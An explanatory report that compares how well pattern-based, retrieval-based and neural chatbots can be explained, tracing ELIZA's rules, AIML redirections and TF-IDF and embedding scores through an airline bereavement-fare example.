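# Which chatbots can be explained? Pattern-based, retrieval-based and neural generative systems compared

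## What counts as explaining a chatbot's reply

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to people in ordinary language, usually in writing. The first, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, appeared in 1966 and imitated a psychotherapist. Companies now use chatbots to answer customers, and hospitals, schools and museums have tried them too. Some replies are wrong, and a wrong reply can cost someone money or cause worse harm, so people want to know why a chatbot replied as it did. How well they can find out depends a good deal on whether the program fills in a written pattern, picks a stored sentence, or composes a new sentence with a neural network.

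One example applies to all three kinds of chatbot. A passenger asks an airline's chatbot, "Can I claim the bereavement fare after I have flown?" A bereavement fare is a reduced price that some airlines offer to people who travel because of a death in the family. Suppose this airline accepts claims only before the flight, but the chatbot answers yes.

### Three ways to arrive at a wrong yes

A pattern-based chatbot compares the message with patterns that its developers wrote by hand. Each pattern has a reply template, sometimes with gaps that the program fills with the user's own words. For example, ELIZA could turn "I'm depressed" into "I'm sorry to hear that you are depressed". Here the pattern might be any message that contains "bereavement fare". The program finds that phrase and sends the attached sentence, so if the answer is yes, someone wrote that answer in advance.

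A retrieval-based chatbot stores many earlier conversations. It scores the stored sentences for their similarity to the new message, takes the closest one, and sends the reply that followed it. The closest match to the passenger's question might be another customer's "Can I claim a refund after I have flown?", to which the right answer was yes. A person wrote this reply too, but in answer to the other customer's question.

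A neural generator writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its neural network, now almost always a large language model, is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numerical settings called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these settings using enormous amounts of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The generator may answer the passenger with a yes, a deadline and instructions for the form, in a sentence that nobody had written before.

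### Interpretable systems and black boxes

The first two programs look open to inspection in a way that the third does not. Wahde and Virgolin (2022), in *Conversational Agents*, a survey chapter from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, turn that impression into a division between interpretable systems and black boxes. (They reserve "chatbot" for programs that make casual conversation and would call the airline's program a task-oriented agent. Everyday usage covers both, and so does their division.)

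In their account, interpretable systems consist of "interpretable primitives", which are components a person can understand, such as an if-then rule, a sorting function, or a pattern with its template. Each one carries out a high-level operation directly, whereas in a deep neural network the same operation emerges from a huge number of parameters acting together.

Wahde and Virgolin prefer this division to the common one between "rule-based" systems and "AI". They point out that the word "rule" is generic enough to describe the individual components of a deep network. Developers can also use machine learning to build so-called rule-based systems, and such systems have always been part of AI.

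The chapter classes pattern-based and retrieval-based chatbots as interpretable, and generative chatbots as black boxes only if they rely strongly on deep networks. A program that strung words together from a small table of word-pair frequencies, for example, would be generative but still interpretable. It would converse poorly, however, and deep networks already dominated generative chatbots when the chapter came out, so the exception applies to few chatbots that people use. The boundary is less clear for retrieval-based chatbots, because the chapter also describes some that rank their stored replies with a deep network.

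Wahde and Virgolin give an example of primitives at work in an earlier position paper, *The five Is* (2021). The paper proposes five design principles for conversational systems and illustrates the first with the question "which is the second largest city in France?" The program finds every French city in its database, sorts the list by population in ascending order, takes the second element and extracts its name. Each primitive has a plain description of itself, and the program can join these descriptions into an explanation for the user.

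The example contains an error: ascending order puts the smallest city first, so the steps return the second *smallest* city in France. The generated explanation repeats the error in plain English because it reports the steps as they are. This shows that a readable system can still be wrong, but it is also fairly good evidence for the approach, because someone unfamiliar with the system can find the error without running anything and fix it by changing one word.

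Wahde and Virgolin care about the division mainly because of high-stakes uses such as medicine and bank credit. They argue that an explanation of a black box generally covers only the event under study. The system may treat two questions differently even if they look alike to a person, so an explanation of its first reply may not apply to the second. Biases that a black box picks up from its training data are also harder to find before release. They expect ethical and legal pressure to eventually force a shift, at least in sensitive fields, towards systems whose decisions people can follow and correct.

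*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) had already objected to sorting systems by type. Lipton's strictest test of transparency, *simulatability*, requires that a person be able to take the input and the whole model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A long enough rule list fails this test, and Lipton notes that an unwieldy one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A second test, *decomposability*, requires only that each part have an intuitive explanation, which is close to what Wahde and Virgolin want from their primitives. A third is whether people understand the learning procedure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies models by these tests, though it calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

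For chatbots, Lipton's objection weakens the division less than it first seems to. Lipton also distinguishes the size of a whole model from the length of the computation behind one output. A pattern-based chatbot might hold tens of thousands of patterns, far more than anyone can keep in mind, but a single reply uses only a handful of them. Today's neural generators are also far from compact. The objection has more force against a claim to know everything that a large rulebook could produce.

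### Seeing every part

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes black boxes that are proprietary from functions too complicated for any human to comprehend. Publishing a model removes the secrecy but doesn't make a complicated function easier to understand.

Suppose the airline gives an investigator the source code, all the weights, and every number the network computed before answering yes. The investigator could repeat the arithmetic and get the same answer, but it would consist of billions of multiplications, with no labels to show which ones concern fares.

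According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), published weights give researchers a model's internal states and the probability of every possible output, which is enough to answer many questions about how the model works. Questions about the role of the training data often require more, such as the data itself or snapshots from earlier in training. Access alone is not enough, though. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues note that researchers can observe and alter a network's internal states far more easily than those of a brain, but that methods for understanding those states still lag behind what the models can do. Part of the reason is that developers design the training procedure but, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out, do not specify what the model learns.

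*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) makes a similar point about designers, who may still not understand how their network learned even with full access to the training process. Lack of access therefore can't be the only cause of the opacity. Stein and Raidl trace it to training, in which small differences in the starting weights or the data can grow into large ones and each update feeds into the next. They think some of this opacity may be irreducible. Their argument is conceptual and concerns how networks develop, so it leaves open how much anyone could learn about a finished network.

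Pattern-based chatbots have a milder version of the gap. The source code shows how matching works in general, but only a log kept at the time would show which pattern matched the passenger's message last March.

*Seeing without knowing*, an article on algorithmic accountability, objects that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. One can also explain something about a decision without seeing inside the system. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) observes that nobody asks human decision-makers for the flow of signals through their neurons. To learn whether race affected a loan decision, an examiner can change only the applicant's race and see whether the outcome changes. With the airline's chatbot, one could replace "after" with "before" and see whether it still answers yes. The method suits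 loans better than conversation because a loan application is already a list of named factors, while a sentence is not. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider translating raw inputs into terms people use a key technical challenge.

### Kinds of explanation

The vocabulary is inconsistent. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses "interpretability" for a general understanding of internal mechanisms and "explainability" for justifying individual outputs to the people concerned, but many authors treat the two words as synonyms. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study with practitioners from industry and academia, found no agreement on what explainability means, and 73% of interviewees reported low satisfaction with current methods.

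A system is *interpretable* if a person can read and follow its parts. For example, the rule "If the message contains 'bereavement fare', send sentence 12" both produces the reply and explains it.

A *post-hoc* explanation comes after the reply, from a separate method or from the system itself, rather than from inspecting the mechanism that produced the reply. A developer might delete the words of the passenger's question one at a time and report which deletion changes the answer. Or the passenger might ask the chatbot why it said yes and be told, "Because our policy allows late claims."

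That reply is *plausible*, meaning that it convinces people. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and the passenger cannot tell whether this one does. Both definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, since people act on it. They also warn against testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right or helps them. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlights would show them when the model was right, but none of the highlights would accurately describe the model's reasoning.

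Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well can be unfaithful. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, someone could build a fairly accurate imitation that uses race, and then tell a defendant that race was the reason, although the original model never used it. Rudin also argues that no separate explanation of a black box can be perfectly faithful, because a perfect one would be the same as the model and nobody would need the original. This seems right for explanations that stand in for an entire model, but a statement about one reply can leave out almost everything about the model and still be true. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation may be faithful enough for some tasks or inputs and not for others.

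Finally, explanations differ in scope. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) defines an explanation as *local* if it covers one output and *general* (or global) if it covers the system's overall logic. "It said yes because the question resembled one about refunds" is local. "It never promises money unless the booking system confirms the claim" is general, and no number of local explanations can establish it.

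### Who is asking

An explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to the passenger. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists six roles people can have in relation to a machine-learning system, from its creators to those whose personal data was used to train it. Four audiences matter most for a chatbot.

A developer needs to see the mechanism to improve the program. A user needs to know whether to rely on the reply and how to contest it if it is wrong. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) recommends simple, accessible explanations for end users such as patients. Wahde and Virgolin make the same distinction in their principles, with readable primitives for the system's designers and spoken explanations for everyone else.

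Tomsett and colleagues group investigators and regulators together as "examiners", but the two often need different things. An investigator works backwards from one past reply, so the system must either have stored its decisions with their explanations or be able to regenerate the same explanations later. If the investigator wants to try variations of the question, the system must also respond as it would have at the time of the original reply, which is hard to do when a model keeps changing. A regulator deciding whether the chatbot may operate cares more about replies it has not given yet.

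### Five questions

The five questions below are this comparison's own yardstick and not a standard from the literature. Each applies to all three kinds of chatbot.

1. Which steps led to the reply? For the airline, this means the path from the passenger's message to the word "yes".
2. Where did its content come from? Someone may have typed the false policy into a template, or it may sit in an old conversation about refunds, or it may have no identifiable source.
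3. What change of input would have changed it? Perhaps "before" instead of "after" would have done so, or perhaps only a different spelling.
4. What can the system ever say? The airline would like to know whether any customer, with any wording, could obtain the same false promise.
5. Can someone correct a fault and check the correction? Removing this particular yes is of limited use if a rephrased question brings it back, or if the repair breaks the answer about refunds.

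Doshi-Velez and colleagues give a shorter list of questions for decisions in general: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why similar cases were decided differently. This report's third question covers much of the same ground. It adds the questions about content and range because a chatbot produces sentences. A loan decision is a yes or a no, so nobody needs to ask where its wording came from or what else the bank's program might produce.

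Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verification like any other. Their cautionary example is attention, a component of many neural networks that shows how much weight each input word receives. Researchers took it for a built-in explanation until later tests cast doubt on its faithfulness.

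## How pattern-based chatbots reply from written rules

Pattern-based chatbots are arguably the most readable of the three kinds, and the first one, ELIZA, is small enough for a reader to test that claim by hand. Weizenbaum built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1964 and 1966. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) set out to remove the program's mystery, beginning with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". He expected people who learned how it worked to decide that they could have written it themselves and to stop calling it intelligent.

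ELIZA consists of a general program and a script, a separate file of keywords and the replies that go with them. A new script gives ELIZA a new subject or even a new language; Weizenbaum mentions scripts in Welsh and German. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without the patient finding it odd. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose.

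### From "you hate me" to "I hate you"

Suppose a user types "It seems like you hate me". The example comes from Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024), in *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, who trained a neural network to imitate ELIZA, and it differs by one word from Weizenbaum's own. In the simplest account, ELIZA compares the sentence with a *decomposition template*:

`0 YOU 0 ME`

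Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The template splits the sentence into four numbered pieces: (1) it seems like, (2) you, (3) hate, (4) me. Its *reassembly rule* is "What makes you think I 3 you?", and ELIZA replaces the 3 with piece 3 to produce "What makes you think I hate you?" ELIZA doesn't use the meaning of "hate", so it would handle "It seems like you envy me" the same way.

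The full program chooses among many templates by keyword. ELIZA reads the message from left to right and looks up each word in the script's list of keywords. Each keyword can have a rank, which is 0 by default. If a keyword outranks all those before it, ELIZA puts it at the top of a list called the keystack. Otherwise, it goes to the bottom. During the same pass, ELIZA replaces "you" with "I", "me" with "you" and so on.

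Keyword ranks can change how ELIZA replies to a sentence like "I know everybody laughed at me". Without them, ELIZA would pick "I" because it comes first, and might reply, "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum thought "everybody" was more revealing, since people who say it usually have someone in mind. Giving "everybody" a higher rank lets ELIZA ask who in particular the user is thinking of.

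In the DOCTOR script that Weizenbaum printed with the paper, "like" is also a keyword, with rank 10, while "you" has no rank. The route to the reply is therefore longer than the simple account suggests:

| Step | What ELIZA does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scans the words and swaps the pronouns | IT SEEMS LIKE I HATE YOU |
| 2 | Orders the keywords it found | LIKE (rank 10), then YOU (rank 0) |
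| 3 | Tries the first template for LIKE, which needs "am", "is", "are" or "was" somewhere before "like" | No match |
| 4 | Tries the second template for LIKE, a bare 0, which fits anything and carries the instruction NEWKEY | Drops LIKE and moves on to YOU |
| 5 | Tries `0 I REMIND YOU OF 0` and `0 I ARE 0` | No match |
| 6 | Tries `0 I 0 YOU` | (1) IT SEEMS LIKE (2) I (3) HATE (4) YOU |
| 7 | Takes the next reassembly rule on this template's list | First time: WHY DO YOU THINK I HATE YOU. Second time: YOU LIKE TO THINK I HATE YOU - DON'T YOU. Third time: WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU |

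(The templates for YOU contain "I" because ELIZA has already swapped the pronouns.)

In a fresh conversation, DOCTOR gives the expected reply only the third time an input matches the template. The template has seven reassembly rules, and ELIZA uses each in turn before repeating any. Any sentence that matches the template moves ELIZA to the next rule, so an earlier "You don't argue with me" would have done so too.

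ELIZA has two ways to reply when a message contains no keyword, one of which is to use a reply it stored earlier. Whenever "my" is the top keyword in a message, ELIZA makes a second reply from that message and adds it to a queue. In the paper's sample conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here". Many turns later she types only "Bullies", which matches no keyword, and ELIZA prints a stored question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. ELIZA picked this question because it was first in the queue, although the choice looks like insight.

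If no memory is due, ELIZA replies with a stock remark that suits any message, such as "Please go on". DOCTOR has four of these remarks and uses them in turn.

### The airline's question in AIML and ChatScript

Richard Wallace and a community of volunteers developed the Artificial Intelligence Markup Language (AIML) from the mid-1990s and used it to write a chatbot called A.L.I.C.E. The basic unit of AIML is the *category*, which pairs a pattern with a reply. In AIML, the reply is called a template, whereas in ELIZA the template is the part that matches the input. An asterisk in an AIML pattern stands for one or more words.

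An airline might have these two categories:

```
<category>
  <pattern>CAN I CLAIM THE BEREAVEMENT FARE</pattern>
  <template>Yes, you can. Please fill in our claim form.</template>
</category>

<category>
  <pattern>CAN I CLAIM THE BEREAVEMENT FARE *</pattern>
  <template><srai>CAN I CLAIM THE BEREAVEMENT FARE</srai></template>
</category>
```

The `srai` tag (for "symbolic reduction in artificial intelligence") redirects the program to another pattern. Wahde and Virgolin show how "What are you called" can reuse the reply to "What is your name", so the chatbot's author writes the name only once. In the airline's file, someone probably added the second category to catch harmless endings like "please" or "for my sister".

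The passenger asks, "Can I claim the bereavement fare after I have flown?" The second pattern matches, with "after I have flown" in place of the asterisk. The redirection passes on only the words inside the tag, so the ending is lost. The first pattern then matches exactly, and the chatbot answers yes. That answer is correct for someone who hasn't flown yet, and the redirection is sensible for most endings, but together they produce a false promise.

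ChatScript, which Bruce Wilcox released in 2011, lets authors cover more wordings with fewer rules. Its patterns can ask for words in any order, and they can use *concepts*, which are named lists of words with a shared meaning. The airline could define a concept `~flown` containing "flown", "flew" and "landed", and then write:

`?: ( << bereavement fare ~flown >> ) No. Please claim before you fly.`

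The opening `?:` restricts the rule to questions. The rule is short and clear, but a reader has to look up the list to know what it matches. ChatScript comes with about 2,000 ready-made concepts and can correct the user's spelling before matching, so one line may depend on a lot of material elsewhere.

### What a reader can learn from the rules

The steps behind a reply can be fully recovered, as the trace for "hate" shows. Tracing a reply requires the message, the script, and the position of each counter and the contents of the memory queue at that moment. AIML also lets a program pick at random from several replies, and then only a log shows which one the user saw.

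A reply's content comes only from the user's message and the script. In "What makes you think I hate you", the word "hate" comes from the user and the rest from the script. A version history can also show who wrote the airline's "Yes, you can" and when, but not whether it was true. Weizenbaum also notes that the rules carry their author's assumptions about the world, such as that "everybody" usually means somebody.

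Reading the rules is often enough to tell which changes to the input will change the reply. If the user writes "It is like you hate me", the first template for LIKE matches and DOCTOR asks "In what way". If she adds "computer" at the end, she gets "Do computers worry you", because "computer" has the higher rank, 50. If she puts a comma before "computer", the addition has no effect, since ELIZA discards whatever follows a comma once it has found a keyword. With the airline's categories, changing "after" to "before" has no effect either, which is especially useful to know because that word decides the passenger's claim.

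If the replies have no gaps, it is easy to find everything the system can say. An airline employee can search the file for every "yes" and read them all. Gaps make this harder because they are filled with the user's words. If a user tells DOCTOR "You promised a refund to me" when the template's fourth reply is due, it will print "Really, I promised a refund to you", a sentence no author wrote. An examiner can list every frame in the DOCTOR script, but not every sentence it might produce.

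To start correcting the fault, the airline adds a category for CAN I CLAIM THE BEREAVEMENT FARE AFTER *, with the answer no. AIML matches this category before the broader one because it has a word where the broader one has only an asterisk. The passenger's exact question now gets the right answer, but "Can I claim the bereavement fare once I have flown?" still gets a yes. The remaining error is at least visible in the file, and Weizenbaum counts this among the advantages of writing scripts, because they show the limits of the author's understanding of the subject.

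### When readable rules interact

A repair can also break something else. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) show how a user could add rules to an early version of ELIZA during a conversation. They add the keyword "hi", with a reply that repeats the rest of the greeting, and then change that reply to "goodbye". This works for "hi to the cats of the world", but ELIZA answers "hi to all my friends" with "Your friends", because "my" has rank 2 and "hi" has none. They fix this by giving "hi" a rank of 9.

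The new rank also changes the replies to many other inputs that contain "hi". With the published DOCTOR script, "hi I remember my father" would have produced "Do you often think of your father", since "remember" has rank 5. After the change, it would produce "Goodbye you remember your father". Both rules and the number 9 are easy to read, but to foresee this problem, the author would have had to consider "hi" alongside every keyword ranked between 0 and 9.

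Weizenbaum's largest script had about 50 keywords, which makes 1,225 pairs that could appear in the same message. A person could check that many in a few days. A file of 10,000 patterns has about 50 million pairs, too many for anyone to read through. Unlike with a neural network, the cause of a bad reply takes only minutes to find, but this only partly reassures a regulator because the bad reply has to turn up first.

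There is also a limit in principle, because ELIZA's scripting system is *Turing complete*, meaning that with enough time and memory it could carry out any computation a computer can. Anthony Hay and Peter Millican showed this in 2022. Hay's project page, *Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 ELIZA recreated in C++*, links to scripts that turn ELIZA into a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The 1966 paper describes one ingredient, an instruction called PRE that rewrites the user's text and passes the result to another keyword. That keyword's rules may rewrite the text again, so a script can loop.

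Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. It follows that no tool can correctly determine, for every ELIZA script, whether a certain reply will ever appear. Someone who has read every line of a script may still be unable to predict what it does without running it.

The theorem covers all possible scripts, but most real ones are more predictable. In DOCTOR, no chain of references between keywords loops back to its start, so every message gets a reply after a limited number of steps. An author who wants predictable behaviour can rule out such loops, and a simple program can check for them. AIML files need the same check, because two categories that redirect to each other would never produce an answer.

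### The ELIZA effect

ELIZA's replies came from written rules, but Weizenbaum reports that some users were very hard to convince that they weren't talking to a human. He later told a story, which The Open University reproduces, about his secretary. She had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The *ELIZA effect* is now the name for people's readiness to believe that a program understands them.

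According to Weizenbaum, the user supplies most of the chatbot's apparent understanding. She assumes that her partner has knowledge and reasons, and she interprets each reply to fit that assumption. Just by conversing, users arrived at "it understood me", which was a plausible explanation of the replies, but the faithful explanation was the keystack.

The secretary's reaction counts against part of the hope behind "to explain is to explain away". She surely knew that ELIZA was a program, and knowing it didn't spoil the conversation for her. But this is a single anecdote, and nobody recorded whether she had ever traced a reply through the rules. It is safer to conclude that an interpretable chatbot helps the people who inspect it, and that most users will never do so.

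ELIZA's fallback reply, "Please go on", also strengthened the illusion of understanding by hiding that no rule had matched. Weizenbaum wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives had been to hide its lack of understanding, and that a useful successor would have to reveal it. An airline can easily follow that advice by writing a fallback reply that states the chatbot has no answer.

### Fifty years without the code

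For most of ELIZA's history nobody could inspect the original program, because Weizenbaum published only the method and the DOCTOR script. He had written it in MAD-SLIP, a language that soon fell out of use. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the company BBN, wrote an imitation in the language Lisp from Weizenbaum's paper alone, and it spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Computer scientists came to believe that the original had also been written in Lisp. Jeff Shrager wrote a version in BASIC that a hobbyists' magazine printed in 1977, and hundreds of copies descend from it.

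Many of those copies leave out the parts that make ELIZA's replies hard to anticipate. Shrager has since compared 27 versions. ELIZAGEN's *The Genealogy of ELIZA* reports that the BASIC, Python and JavaScript ones typically lack keyword priority and the memory queue, so someone who read one of them to find out how ELIZA worked usually learned about a simpler program.

In 2021 Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley opened a box of Weizenbaum's papers and found a printout of the original ELIZA. The program proper has 411 lines, according to Software Heritage's *ELIZA*. With the supporting code it comes to about 2,600, mostly without comments. Lane and colleagues had to copy most of it out by hand because text-recognition software couldn't read the faded print. Several functions were missing. They found no documentation for one, LETTER, so they worked out what it must have done from the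 surrounding code and wrote a replacement. After they had also tracked down a single wrong character, ELIZA ran again on 21 December 2024, on a simulated IBM 7094, the type of computer Weizenbaum had used.

The printout contains an earlier version of the program than the one in the paper. It has no keystack and no NEWKEY instruction, so the trace for "It seems like you hate me" describes the published design and wouldn't work on this version. It doesn't support PRE either. When the team ran it with the published script, it handled most of the paper's sample conversation correctly, but it answered "You are like my father in some ways" with "= DIT", an instruction from the script that it had failed to carry out. The script was the same readable text as in 1966, but its effect depended on the program that processed it.

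Running the code also exposed a bug. A message containing a number, such as "you are 999 today", crashes the program because ELIZA treats the number as an address in the computer's memory. Lane and colleagues had studied the code closely, some of them for years, but they think reading alone probably would not have revealed the bug.

On other points, the code corrected or completed the published account. Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA chooses the wording of a stored memory at random, and that it brings the memory back when "a certain counting mechanism" is in a particular state, which he didn't specify. The code revealed that state. It also showed that the choice of wording isn't random but depends, as Hay explains in *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, on a number that the program calculates from the last word of the user's message. Before the code was discovered, Hay saw no way to build an ELIZA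 that was sure to give the replies of 1966.

An investigator who wants to know why the airline's chatbot said yes last March faces the same problem on a smaller scale. She needs the rule file as it stood in March, the version of the software that ran it, and the passenger's earlier messages. If the airline has kept only today's rules, she can fully explain how the current chatbot would have replied, but the March chatbot followed slightly different rules.

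## How retrieval-based chatbots choose from stored text

A retrieval-based chatbot uses a formula to score how similar the user's message is to each stored question, then sends the reply that followed the most similar one. Wahde and Virgolin also mention a variant that compares the message with the stored replies directly. The chatbot has no patterns to read, but anyone with access can read the stored text, so only the choice of reply needs explaining. How well anyone can explain that choice depends on the scoring formula.

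### Matching by shared words

A common score counts the words two sentences share and gives more weight to rare ones. Its name is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. The program turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with one place for every word in its dictionary. The number in each place is the product of two factors. Term frequency is how often the word occurs in the sentence, divided by the number of words in the sentence. Inverse document frequency is

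`IDF(w) = log(M / M_w)`

where M is the number of stored sentences and M_w is the number of them that contain the word w. A word that occurs in every stored sentence therefore gets a weight of log 1, which is zero.

To compare a message u with a stored sentence s, the program calculates their cosine similarity:

`similarity(u, s) = (u_1 × s_1 + u_2 × s_2 + ...) / (|u| × |s|)`

Each product in the sum corresponds to one word and is zero unless both sentences contain that word. The lengths |u| and |s| are each the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the corresponding list. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 when the sentences have no weighted word in common.

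Suppose the airline's chatbot stores only four questions, each with its reply:

1. can I get a refund
2. can I change my flight
3. can I claim a bereavement fare
4. where is my bag

A customer types "can I claim a bereavement refund". With natural logarithms, "claim", "bereavement" and "refund" each have an IDF of ln 4, or 1.39, because each occurs in one of the four questions. The word "a" occurs in two and gets 0.69, while "can" and "I" occur in three and get 0.29. The division by sentence length cancels out in the cosine, so it makes no difference here. The two best matches score as follows (figures rounded):

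| Word in the message | Added to the score of "can I get a refund" | Added to the score of "can I claim a bereavement fare" |
|---|---|---|
| can | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| I | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| claim | 0 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| bereavement | 0 | 0.300 |
| refund | 0.358 | 0 |
| Total | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The question about changing a flight scores 0.03, all of it from the words "can" and "I", and the one about the bag scores 0. The chatbot sends the reply stored with the bereavement question.

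Many search systems use a refinement of this score, BM25. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, give it as

`BM25(Q, D) = sum over the words t in Q of IDF(t) × f(t,D) × (k1 + 1) / (f(t,D) + k1 × K_D)`

Here f(t,D) is how often word t occurs in the stored text D, and K_D grows with the length of D. The constant k1 limits how much repeating a word can raise the score. This formula is longer but is still a sum with one term per shared word, so anyone can make the same kind of table for it.

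### What the breakdown explains

The table explains the choice exactly because its entries are all the numbers that the chatbot adds up, so no separate method has to estimate anything. It is as faithful as an explanation can be, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

It also supports predictions. If the customer had typed "get" instead of "claim", the refund question would have scored higher, by 0.84 to 0.40. A word that is missing from a stored question also affects that question's score, though less visibly. "Refund" doesn't occur in the bereavement question, but it makes |u| larger, and without it that question would have scored 0.84 instead of 0.70.

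All this explains only the choice of reply. Suppose the reply stored with the bereavement question is "Yes, please fill in our claim form", which an employee once wrote to a customer who hadn't flown yet. The table can't show whether that reply is true for the next customer, or what the employee knew when writing it.

The passenger's question from the first section, "Can I claim the bereavement fare after I have flown?", scores 0.96 against the stored bereavement question, which is almost a perfect match. The Program drops "after", "have" and "flown" because they occur in none of the four stored questions and so have no weights. If the passenger had asked about claiming "before I have flown", the program would have given the same score and also answered yes.

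### Synonyms and word order

A customer who types "reimbursement for a funeral ticket" wants to know about the bereavement fare, but the only word the message shares with the stored questions is "a". The refund and bereavement questions both contain it. The refund question is slightly shorter, so it scores higher (0.33 against 0.27), and the customer gets an answer about refunds. Anyone who looks at the score breakdown will see at once that the match depends on "a". The airline could set a minimum score below which the chatbot says it has no answer.

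Developers usually reduce words to a basic form first, so that "cats" counts as "cat" and "better" as "good". This helps the chatbot match different forms of the same word, but not related words such as "funeral" and "bereavement".

The TF-IDF score ignores word order. "I paid after the airline changed my flight" and "The airline changed my flight after I paid" contain the same eight words, so they get the same list of numbers, even though they describe the events in opposite orders. Basic TF-IDF also ignores earlier messages in the conversation.

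Matching by words can also connect unrelated texts. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) gives the example of the query "when does the fall start", for which BM25 preferred a passage about the speed of falling objects. The paper uses MS MARCO, Microsoft's collection of web-search questions and passages. For 988 of its 6,980 test questions, BM25 failed to place the right passage among its first 1,000 results.

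### Matching by learned embeddings

Neural matching addresses these failures. In dense retrieval, a neural network called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole text. Training adjusts the encoder until questions and the texts that answer them get similar embeddings. An encoder trained on enough text can place "funeral" near "bereavement" even if nobody has specified that the words are related. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the texts are still compared by cosine, and only the way of obtaining the numbers has changed.

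The encoder processes the message and the stored text separately, so the airline can compute the embeddings of all its stored text in advance and encode only each new message as it arrives.

A *reranker* processes the message and one candidate together, so it can compare their words directly. This takes far more computation because each pair must be processed from scratch, so developers normally run it only on a shortlist. In *How Can AI Find My Model?* (2026), for example, an embedding search picks the ten best pieces of text, and a language model gives each a relevance score from 0 to 100.

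Some chatbots combine readable and neural stages. Wahde and Virgolin describe one in which TF-IDF selects possible replies and a deep network ranks them, taking earlier exchanges into account. A table of shared words would explain why a reply was selected, but not why the network ranked it first.

### Why the learned score has no word-by-word breakdown

A dense retriever's score is also a sum of products. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) studied encoders at the health-technology company Doctolib that produce 1,024 or 3,072 numbers per text. The sum has as many terms, and anyone with the embeddings can print every term.

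However, the rows of that table would have no names, because nobody assigned a meaning to each number. In TF-IDF, the seventh number might belong only to "claim", but in an embedding it depends on every word in the sentence and on their order, because all the words pass through the network's layers before it is produced. Changing "after" to "before" can shift all 1,024 numbers a little, and no part of the sum belongs to a particular word such as "bereavement".

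Standard methods for dividing a neural network's output among its input words don't apply directly either. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) explains that a similarity score comes from multiplying two embeddings, so a word's contribution depends on the other text. "Bereavement" in the message may raise one stored question's score and lower another's. An explanation therefore has to divide the score among pairs of words, one from each text.

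### Giving credit to words

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) worked out how to do that in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*. They started from integrated gradients, an established method that changes a blank input into the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part along the way. They extended it to two inputs, producing a grid with the tokens of one sentence down the side and those of the other along the top. The grid's entries add up to the score. In one of their examples, the grid correctly links "not ... good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

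The entries add up exactly only if the developer changes the encoder first. Möller and colleagues had to shift all embeddings so that the blank input's embedding was zero, replace the cosine with a plain dot product, and retrain the encoder. Their best adjusted model did 1.7 points worse than the original at matching human judgements of similarity. An airline that wanted exact explanations would have to deploy the adjusted model, because the adjusted model's grid doesn't describe the original. There is an approximate version of the method for unmodified encoders.

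The grids are also hard to read. The strongest 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but this figure varied between sentence pairs with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues needed at least 78% of all pairs to account for the score reliably. For two sentences of ten tokens each, that is 78 entries, many of them negative. The researchers conclude that the method can show which pairs matter to a score "but not why".

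In *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (2025), Yüksel and Jaap Kamps at the University of Amsterdam used a simpler version of the same basic method. They replaced the query's tokens with blank padding while leaving the document unchanged, and measured what each query token contributed. They then did the same for the document's tokens, leaving the query unchanged. To explain a whole ranking, they summed each token's contributions over the top 25 documents.

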